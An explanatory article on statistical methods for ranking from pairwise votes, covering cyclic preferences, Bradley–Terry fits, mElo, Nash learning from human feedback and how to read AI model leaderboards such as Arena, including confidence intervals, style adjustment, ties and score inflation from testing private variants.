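Published figures on cycles are easy to misread because some statisticians call any departure from additivity cyclic. In the 20-to-10 example, the log-odds from A to B to C and back to A sum to 0.69 + 0.69 − 0.69 = 0.69, but additivity requires zero. By this definition the data have a cyclic part, even though A beats both B and C, and B beats C. Singh and Davidov (2026) use the word similarly in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*. They describe violations of additivity as common, and their new tests found previously unnoticed violations in real data.

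Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight datasets and rejected it for all of them. Changes in players' skill may have contributed, because the model they tested assumes that strengths stay fixed. Tang and colleagues also note that a consistent order is hard to test for, because most pairs of players never meet. We can therefore learn little from their results about how common true cycles are.

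Votes comparing AI models provide denser data. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses 57,477 public votes from Chatbot Arena. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes leaves 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. The paper fits Bradley–Terry scores to these votes, then simulates the votes 2,000 times as if the scores were exactly right. The real votes departed from additivity more than sampling noise would explain (p = 0.008). This shows that the Bradley–Terry model isn't exactly true, but not that visitors' majority preferences formed cycles. Pooling visitors with different tastes could produce the same result.

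*Ranking Unraveled* (2024) counts triples in Chatbot Arena data in which one model beats a second by majority and the second beats a third. The Bradley–Terry ranking puts the three in that order in 77% of cases. The other 23% aren't necessarily cycles, because some majorities may rest on few votes and be due to luck, and failures of additivity alone can also make the ranking put models in the wrong order.

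The most detailed recent measurements come from *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026), which tested seven language models on four sets of 50 items. From each pair, the models chose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the larger city, or the isotope with the longer half-life. Every model saw every pair many times, in both orders and with four versions of the instructions.

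For each triple of items, Chawla and colleagues measured how far the first item's win rate against the last fell short of what strong stochastic transitivity requires. They compared the average shortfall with that in simulated data that had a consistent order and the same amount of sampling noise. In every combination they reported, the real shortfall was larger than noise would explain, even with the instructions and the order of presentation held fixed.

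The excess was 0.02 percentage points when Qwen 3.6 35B compared cities and 9.2 points when OLMo 3 7B chose whom to sacrifice. The smallest excesses may not mean much, because the simulations use the approximation that choices depend only on the gap between two items' average win rates. Some violations were true cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

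Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model has several orderings and uses different ones for different answers. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared cities by population, its main inferred ordering put Denver 41st. Two others, which together were used 41% of the time, put it third. Denver is actually 19th, so the disagreement reflects factual confusion rather than conflicting values. Mixtures of orderings usually predicted new comparisons at least as well as a single ordering did. But noise shared by similar items, as in the typing-error example, could produce similar data, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish the two explanations.

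These tasks also differ from an AI judge's usual work of comparing two responses to a prompt. *ELSPR* (2025) proposes measuring, for that setting, the share of responses that belong to some circle of verdicts. This share is hard to interpret without knowing what share chance alone would produce, since verdicts decided by coin flips form a circle among three responses a quarter of the time. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats circles mainly as a sign of unreliable verdicts that developers should filter out. It concedes that some circles are genuine, for instance when one response is more accurate and another more creative, and that filtering can remove useful data.

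### Ratings with several numbers

If one number per item isn't enough, we can use more. David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed *multidimensional Elo*, or mElo, in 2018. In its simplest form, each item has an ordinary score and a point (x, y) on a plane. The log-odds of item 1 beating item 2 are

score 1 − score 2 + (x₁y₂ − y₁x₂)

The term in brackets can represent cycles. If three items have equal scores and their points are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 0.89, each item beats the next at odds of about 2 to 1, as in the rotated groups.

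The extra numbers take more data to learn, and Tang and colleagues gave this as the reason a similar method, Elo2k, predicted poorly on sparse data. *A Practical Guide to the Multi-Dimensional Elo Rating System* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, identifies another problem. The size of an ordinary Elo update depends on how surprising the result was, but an mElo update also grows with the distance of the opponent's point from the origin. Distant points therefore cause large updates, which can push points further out, while points near the origin can shrink towards it.

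The preprint simulates two players whose points start 0.1 from the origin, with one player winning 60% of the games. With a step size of 0.9, the points shrink by an average of about 1.6% per game, so the predicted win rate drifts to 50%. This step size is extreme, equivalent to K = 156 in ordinary Elo. By the preprint's formula, a step size equivalent to K = 32 causes shrinkage only if the better player wins less than about 52% of the games. The proposed remedy is to scale each step by the length of the two players' vectors, which keeps the steps within bounds.

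According to the preprint, this fault probably explains much of mElo's poor record. Tang and colleagues' explanation could also be true. Even when the method works, its ratings are hard to read. Rotating all the points by the same angle leaves every prediction unchanged, so two runs on the same data can give quite different points. If the data contain cycles, the ratings also can't rank the items consistently with every predicted winner.

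### Choosing responses without scores

A *general preference model* is a neural network that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts which response a rater will prefer. It doesn't have to score either response, so it can represent any pattern of preferences, but finding the best of many responses takes more computation. For 500 responses, a reward model calculates 500 scores, while a general preference model needs 124,750 predictions to cover every pair. Even then, there may be no response that beats all the others.

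Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed *Nash learning from human feedback*, a way to train language models on such predictions. A *policy* is a language model's set of probabilities for giving each possible response. Raheja and Pochhi explain that the goal is a policy that no other policy beats on average. In the example with rotated groups, a policy that always gives A loses two thirds of the time to one that always gives C. A policy that gives A, B and C equally often wins half the time against any opponent.

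An uneven cycle leads to uneven probabilities. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 80%. The policy that no other policy beats chooses A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time. The Bradley–Terry fit would give B and C equal scores and put A last. Nash learning uses C less often because C loses heavily to B, the most common response.

Nash learning normally penalises departures from the original model, as RLHF does. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, show that the two methods give the same result if each player tries to maximise the log-odds of winning and those log-odds equal the score of the player's own response minus the score of the opponent's. The opponent's choice then never changes which response is best. In the original version of Nash learning, players maximise the win rate instead, and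 the results agree only approximately, most closely when score gaps are small.

Koriyama and Liang also studied small departures from additivity. In the iterative method they analysed, the first round of training nearly matches RLHF with each response's average advantage over the original model's responses as the reward. The second round includes the main correction for the departure. If preferences are close to additive, developers may therefore gain little from running many rounds.

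Nash learning protects against the worst possible opponent, which Koriyama and Liang consider pessimistic for this purpose. It can also override the preferences of a large minority. In the earlier example, 55% of raters ranked A first and 45% ranked it last. A beats each alternative by majority, so Nash learning without a penalty would always give A.

### Rankings based on majorities

Someone who only needs a ranking can borrow a method from voting theory. The *Kemeny–Young* rule chooses the ranking that contradicts as few pairwise preferences as possible. Finding this ranking exactly takes too long when there are many items, so Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, approximate it by giving each item a score. In *Soft Condorcet Optimization* (SCO), each comparison adds

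1 / (1 + exp((winner's score − loser's score) / τ))

to the total that the method minimises. The constant τ sets how quickly this cost changes with the gap. The cost is close to 0 if the scores clearly agree with the result and close to 1 if they clearly contradict it, so the total roughly counts contradicted results. In the Bradley–Terry model, the cost of a contradicted result keeps growing as the gap widens.

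A *Condorcet winner* is an item that beats every other item by majority. Lanctot and colleagues prove that SCO gives such an item the highest score, which the Bradley–Terry fit doesn't always do. In the example where A beats B and C 55% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, SCO would put A first.

Soft Condorcet Optimization (SCO) was tested on 865 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public archive. On average, its rankings disagreed with the optimal ones on at most 4.3% of pairs. In a second test, on 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a board game for seven players, SCO came closer than Elo and several voting methods to the ranking of players that best fit new games.

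SCO scores show only the order of the items, so we can't turn a gap between them into a win rate. The method also doesn't resolve a real cycle. With the three rotated groups, each group's ranking contradicts 44% of the preferences, and no other ranking contradicts fewer. The three rankings therefore tie under the Kemeny–Young rule, which SCO approximates. Bradley–Terry at least shows the tie by giving the items equal scores.

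### When one score predicts well enough

One argument for single scores is that they often predict about as well as anything else. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, a method with one main score per item gave the best predictions on seven of the eight datasets. Chawla and colleagues found little or no benefit from mixed orderings when AI models compared jokes or cities.

The examples in this section show how much a single score can lose. The table uses Tang and colleagues' measure of prediction error, on which lower is better and always predicting 50% gives 0.693. Its values apply when raters compare all pairs equally often.

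| Example | True win rates known | Bradley–Terry fit | Share of the possible improvement over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair 20 to 10, consistent order | 0.637 | 0.642 | 89% |
| A beats both narrowly, B crushes C | 0.567 | 0.616 | 61% |
| Typing error | 0.528 | 0.599 | 57% |
| Rotated groups | 0.637 | 0.693 | 0% |

When only additivity fails, the scores lose little accuracy. When similarity or a narrow favourite breaks strong stochastic transitivity, the scores still beat a coin flip on average but do worse than one on A against B. In a large pool, a few such pairs hardly affect the average, because a rough order of strength predicts most of the others well. They matter to someone choosing between A and B, for whom the pair's direct results are better evidence than the gap between their scores if the two have met often enough.

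## Reading leaderboards of AI models built from human votes

People choosing between two AI models usually have leaderboard scores to compare, but rarely know how often each model has beaten the other. The best-known leaderboard is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its text leaderboard, with scores based on 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 1520. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was fifth with 1507.

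By the usual formula, Carbon's 7-point lead over Argon means it would get 51% of the votes between the two. Its 20-point lead over Opus 5.5 means 53%, and its 34-point lead over the fifteenth model means 55%.

### From a vote to a score

A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes. The site then reveals the names, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after that don't count towards the ranking.

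Arena discards some votes before it computes scores, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). It limits the number of votes it keeps on the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also drops conversations in which the visitor tried to make a model reveal its identity, which affects less than 4%. Since September 2025, it has also removed users whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

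Arena then fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the remaining votes at once. Some pairs of models are compared much more often than others, partly because Arena shows new and leading models more often. Since July 2025, Arena has therefore weighted each vote in inverse proportion to how often that pair appears. If one pair has 1,000 votes and another has 100, each vote on the second pair counts ten times as much.

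According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site's policy document, this weighting keeps the scores unbiased however often each model appears. The weights matter because the Bradley–Terry model is only approximately true, so the best-fitting scores depend on how often each pair was compared. If it were exactly true, the scores would be right without weights, given enough votes. In the earlier example where half the raters were indifferent, A's lead over C grew when the two were never compared. Weighting would correct for an uneven schedule if A and C were sometimes compared. It can't supply votes for pairs that were never compared, and 427 models make about 91,000 pairs.

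Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) found that Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons, and that a newer model could otherwise look stronger than it was. Newer models' scores vary more, so one at the top is more likely to have got there by luck, even though a batch fit doesn't favour newer models on average. Weighting the votes doesn't solve this, and Arena notes that weighting makes the scores more variable.

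Each score comes with a 95% confidence interval. Arena used to calculate it by resampling the votes many times and refitting the Bradley–Terry model, but now uses a formula. For an AI model with n votes against evenly matched opponents, a simple version of the formula gives the variance of 4/n used earlier. By chance, the number of wins has a variance of n/4, and predicted wins increase at a rate of n/4 per natural unit of score. Dividing the variance by the square of that rate gives 4/n.

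The interval extends about 681/√n Elo points on each side, where n is the model's number of votes. ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology site, published Arena's intervals for the week of 12–18 October. Argon then had 4,892 votes, so the formula gives ±9.7, and its published interval was ±9. Ties make the real intervals narrower than the formula's, and weighting makes them wider.

### When intervals overlap

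In that October week, Argon scored 1525 ± 9 and Opus 5.5 scored 1507 ± 8, so their intervals were one point apart. If the two errors are independent, the margin of error on the 18-point gap is √(9² + 8²), or about 12, which puts Argon's lead between 6 and 30 points. The lead was very probably real, but it corresponds to only 51% to 54% of the votes between the two models.

Two models can be distinguishable even if their intervals overlap, though many readers assume otherwise. On the same list, Gemini 3.8 Flash had 1497 ± 5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 1488 ± 5. The intervals overlap between 1492 and 1493, but the gap between the scores is 9 ± 7, which excludes zero. For the true scores to be equal, Flash would have to be overrated and Kimi underrated by several points each, and both errors are unlikely to occur together.

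Arena's published ranks use the stricter rule. Next to each model's position, Arena gives a *rank spread*, which runs from the model's best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above this model's interval. The worst is one plus the number of models whose intervals extend above this model's lower end. In October, only Argon's interval lay entirely above Opus 5.5's, so the best rank for Opus 5.5 was second. The intervals of eight other models extended above its lower end of 1499, so its worst rank was ninth or lower.

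Carbon's 7-point lead in November is much weaker evidence of a real difference than Argon's 18-point lead in October. If Carbon and Argon each had an interval of ±9, the margin on their gap would be ±13, which is more than Carbon's lead. Each model would need about 19,000 votes for the interval around a 7-point lead to exclude zero.

### Voters and prompts define the contest

Unlike chess players, who all play the same game, models on Arena answer whatever questions visitors choose. Visitors also judge the answers, so a change in who visits or what they ask can shift a model's score even if the model stays the same.

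Suppose model A gets 60% of the votes against B on coding prompts and 45% on all others. If 20% of prompts concern coding, A gets 48% overall and trails by 14 Elo points. If half do, A gets 52.5% and leads by 17. A ranks above B when more than a third of prompts concern coding.

Arena's own categories show such differences. On the same November day, Carbon led the second-place model by only 1 point on prompts about software and IT, instead of 7 (Arena, 2026). The differences are larger on Arena's separate leaderboard for building web pages. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1813 there and Argon scored 1678, which reverses their order on the text leaderboard and implies that Opus would win 69% of the votes between them. Different settings may explain part of the reversal, because Opus ran at maximum reasoning effort on the web leaderboard and at a lower effort on the text leaderboard.

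In May 2026, Arena changed the mix of prompts behind its leaderboards by adding votes from battles that begin in the middle of a conversation. It had begun turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into these battles, each between two randomly chosen models. Their prompts tend to be longer and harder, and are more often about code. Arena warned that scores might shift slightly as it added older votes of this kind.

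Leaderboards on different websites can rank the same models in a different order. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard, also based on the Bradley–Terry model, that collects votes from people using its own chat service. In September 2025, it ranked OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat first and Claude Opus 4.1 second. On Arena's list of November 2026, Opus 4.1 is 92nd, ahead of GPT-5 Chat at 126th. Each list could accurately reflect the preferences of its own voters. The two sites also adjust for different things, and their votes come from different periods.

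### Adjusting for style

Voters tend to prefer long answers with headings, lists and bold text. In an informal analysis of Arena's public data, a blogger who writes as ascl1u tried to predict the winners of about 98,000 battles from 11 features of style and tone, such as word count and number of bullet points, without using the content of the answers. Given one battle that the first model won and one that it lost, the predictions gave it a better chance in the battle it won 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

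Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced an adjustment for style in August 2024. They add terms to the regression that fits the scores. With length as the only feature, the model becomes

log-odds that A wins = score A − score B + γ × (length A − length B) / (length A + length B)

The fit estimates γ together with the scores. Dividing by the total length makes 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. Three more terms of the same kind cover headings, bold text and lists.

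For example, suppose γ is 1 and two models are equally good apart from length, but A writes 750 words and B writes 250. The length term is then 0.5, or 87 Elo points. An ordinary fit would put A 87 points ahead, while the adjusted fit would give the two models equal scores.

The fit can separate length from quality because each model's answers vary in length. If the longer answer tends to win even in battles between the same two models, the fit attributes this to length. If one model always wrote exactly three times as much as every other model, we couldn't tell from its own battles whether people liked its answers or just their length.

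Length had a much larger effect than the other features. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first.

The adjustment may remove too much. A model that explains its reasoning step by step will write longer answers and may also be right more often. If these answers win votes because they are correct, the length term will absorb some of the effect of correctness. Li and his colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest randomised experiments to solve it.

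An adjusted gap estimates how people would vote if both answers had the same length and formatting. Arena appears to use adjusted scores by default on its text leaderboard, so Carbon's predicted 51% against Argon is for answers matched on both. A company whose customers will read the answers as the models write them may care more about the unadjusted score. Arena found that style had different effects in search, and in August 2025 it made the unadjusted fit the default there again.

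Arena now uses the same technique for two other biases, adding a term to the fit for each. In battles that begin in the middle of a chat, voters favoured the answer on the left, an advantage similar to playing White in chess. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier answers.

### Ties and pairs of bad answers

About a third of the votes in Chatbot Arena's public data are ties. Arena's older code counts each tie as half a win for each model, like a draw in chess, even when the voter chose "both are bad". A tie between two excellent answers therefore has the same effect on the scores as a tie between two useless ones, and two models can have equal scores even if voters found nearly all their answers useless.

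Statisticians have extended the Bradley–Terry model to predict ties. In the *Rao–Kupper model*, a voter declares a tie when the difference between two answers seems smaller than a threshold η. With σ as the logistic function again,

chance that A wins = σ(gap − η)

chance that B wins = σ(−gap − η)

and the rest are ties. If η is ln 2, or 0.69, then evenly matched models tie a third of the time. With a gap of 1 natural unit in A's favour, A wins 57.6% of the votes, B wins 15.5% and 26.9% are ties.

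The *Davidson model* instead makes the chances of a win for A, a win for B and a tie proportional to a, b and ν√(ab), where a and b are the strengths of A and B, and ν sets how common ties are. Among votes that aren't ties, the odds of A over B are then a to b, as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

The same votes produce quite different gaps under these methods.

| Treatment of ties | Gap for 57.6% wins, 26.9% ties and 15.5% losses |
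|---|---|
| Half a win for each side | 156 points |
| Rao–Kupper | 174 points |
| Davidson | 228 points |
| Discard the ties | 228 points |

These numbers are all valid, but readers need to know which method produced them. Arena no longer uses the same method for every battle. In battles that begin mid-chat, it discards skipped votes, so every remaining vote picks a winner. As these votes make up a larger share, the gaps between models should grow slightly even if nobody's preferences change.

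A single threshold also fits "both are bad" votes poorly, because they depend on how hard the prompts are and how often both models fail, as well as on how close the models are. Giving each pair of models its own threshold would help, but hundreds of models form far too many pairs to estimate each threshold separately. A practical compromise is to calculate each pair's threshold from a few numbers per model.

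### Publishing the best of several variants

On Arena, a company can test several unreleased versions of a model under code names and then decide which one to release. This is close to entering a chess tournament as ten people and keeping the best result, which a chess player can't do.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined data on 2 million battles and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard. They counted 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard shortly before the release of Llama 4, 10 from Google in the first three months of 2025, and none from academic laboratories. They argue that publishing only the best variant inflates its score.

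We can estimate how much luck alone inflates the top score. If N variants are equally good and each gets n votes, their measured scores have a standard deviation of about 347/√n points. On average, the highest score exceeds the true value by this standard deviation times a factor that grows slowly with N. The factor is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

| Identical variants tested | Inflation with 1,000 votes each | Inflation with 3,000 votes each |
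|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

These are small gaps in chess, but 22 points would cover the distance between first and fifth place on Arena's November list.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table gives 14 for that case, or 12 if a third of the votes are ties, so LMArena's figure looks right. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave much larger gains, but their paper is inconsistent, reporting about 100 points for ten variants in a summary and about 50 for twenty in the main text. LMArena objected that the result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. For ten variants to gain 100 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of 65 points, about six times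 the standard deviation that luck produces with 1,000 votes each.

In practice, variants differ in quality, so part of the gain is real. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and each gets 1,000 votes, the best of 27 will measure about 30 points above average. About 13 of those points will be real and 16 will be luck. LMArena argues that helping companies find their best model is good, which is a fair defense of the real part of the gain.

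Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the difference was noise. It probably was, since the margin of error on the difference is about ±30 points. But a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from this noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

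New votes gradually reduce the inflation. If a variant's score is 22 points too high after 1,000 votes, another 2,000 votes reduce the excess to about 7 points, provided the old votes stay in the fit. Since September 2025, Arena has marked such scores as preliminary until the released model has enough new votes. Its policy still lets companies test several variants and withdraw them.

The other main complaint was that companies received unequal amounts of data. In early 2025, the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka, a small startup. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them,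 to improve visitors' experience.

LMArena also disputed the claim that open models had received under 9% of the data, and put their share at 40.9%. The two figures differ mostly because Singh and colleagues counted only fully open-source models in the lower one. Adding open-weight models brings the researchers' figure to 38.6%.

A company can also get extra chances by submitting copies of a model. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) show that this can benefit the company even if every score is public and voters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Each copy gets its own random votes, and the company cares most about the copy that ranks highest. They note that the top model on Arena at the time beat the twentieth in only 58% of matchups, so a little luck could change the order.

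They propose making each company rank its own models in advance. If the votes contradict that ranking, the models involved all get the lowest of their scores. Suppose a company submits two copies and declares the first one better. If the first scores 1500 and the second 1515, both get 1500. If the first scores 1515 and the second 1500, the scores stand. The company's best result is always the first copy's score, so the second copy gives it no extra chance at a higher score.

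### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every set would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores. In an older Chatbot Arena dataset with 57,477 votes, removing two was enough for one version of GPT-4 to replace another at the top.

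Both votes were losses by the second-placed version to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these move a fitted score more than predictable results do, but the effect is still small. For a model with 5,000 votes, removing one loss in a matchup it would win 90% of the time raises its score by only about an eighth of a point, so the two versions of GPT-4 must have been practically tied. The result is therefore a reason not to read anything into which model is first, rather than evidence that a few votes can move a score far.

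Other leaderboards and sports vary widely.

| Data | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Web page building | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| Men's tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human raters | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench uses 80 carefully written questions and expert raters, which may be why its top-ranked model was harder to displace. It also compared only six models, so the gaps between them may have been larger. Rankings from AI judges were not consistently more or less fragile than rankings from people.

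Huang and colleagues chose which votes to remove after seeing the results, so their figures describe the worst case. Someone who wanted to manipulate the ranking would have to add votes instead. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few hundred false votes, among 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking.

### What a rising score can predict

Claude 3 Opus had about 1254 points on Chatbot Arena in March 2024, and the leader in November 2026 had 1527. The 273-point difference may not be a reliable measure of how much the best models improved over those 32 months, or a sound basis for forecasting later scores.

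The subtraction is valid only if both scores have the same zero. According to Huang and colleagues, Chatbot Arena set its zero by giving Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B 1114 points, while the older code used LLaMA-13B as the reference. Scores move when the reference model changes, or when there is a new estimate of how far it lies behind the others. Between the two dates, the site also introduced the style adjustment and new filters and weights, and its mix of prompts changed.

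Taking both scores from the same day's leaderboard ensures that they share the same zero. But Arena retires older models, so people rarely compare them with new ones, and the gap between distant generations is the sum of many smaller gaps. If the Bradley–Terry model is slightly wrong, that sum can be too large, as in the earlier example with random votes. The safest way to measure progress is to bring the old model back and have people compare it directly with the new one.

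With those precautions, a trend can support a modest forecast. If the top score rises by 50 points a year within a single fit, next year's leader should get about 57% of the votes against this year's, as long as the visitors, their prompts and the site's methods stay much the same. Forecasting which model will be first next month is harder, because new releases can change the order and scores can change even without a new release. Between mid-October and 22 November, Argon fell from 1525 to 1520 while Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 rose from 1494 to 1498.

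Trends in scores can differ from trends in capability, because a model can improve in ways that voters don't notice or don't ask about. Suppose voters find two models' answers equally satisfying on 80% of prompts, and the newer model wins every vote on the harder 20%. If votes on the first group split evenly, the newer model gets 60% of all votes and leads by about 70 points. No further improvement on the harder prompts can widen that lead, because the newer model already wins every vote on them.

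Something like this may be happening on the text leaderboard. Arena added Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and nine months later its high-effort version was still seventh, 24 points behind the leader. With that gap, visitors would choose it over the leader 47% of the time. In October, the top ten text models spanned 31 points, while the top ten on the web page leaderboard spanned 139. Voters can probably judge more easily whether a web page works than which of two good answers is better.

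Scores can also rise faster than capability if companies train their models to do well on Arena's prompts. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't measure how many points such a model would gain with human voters.
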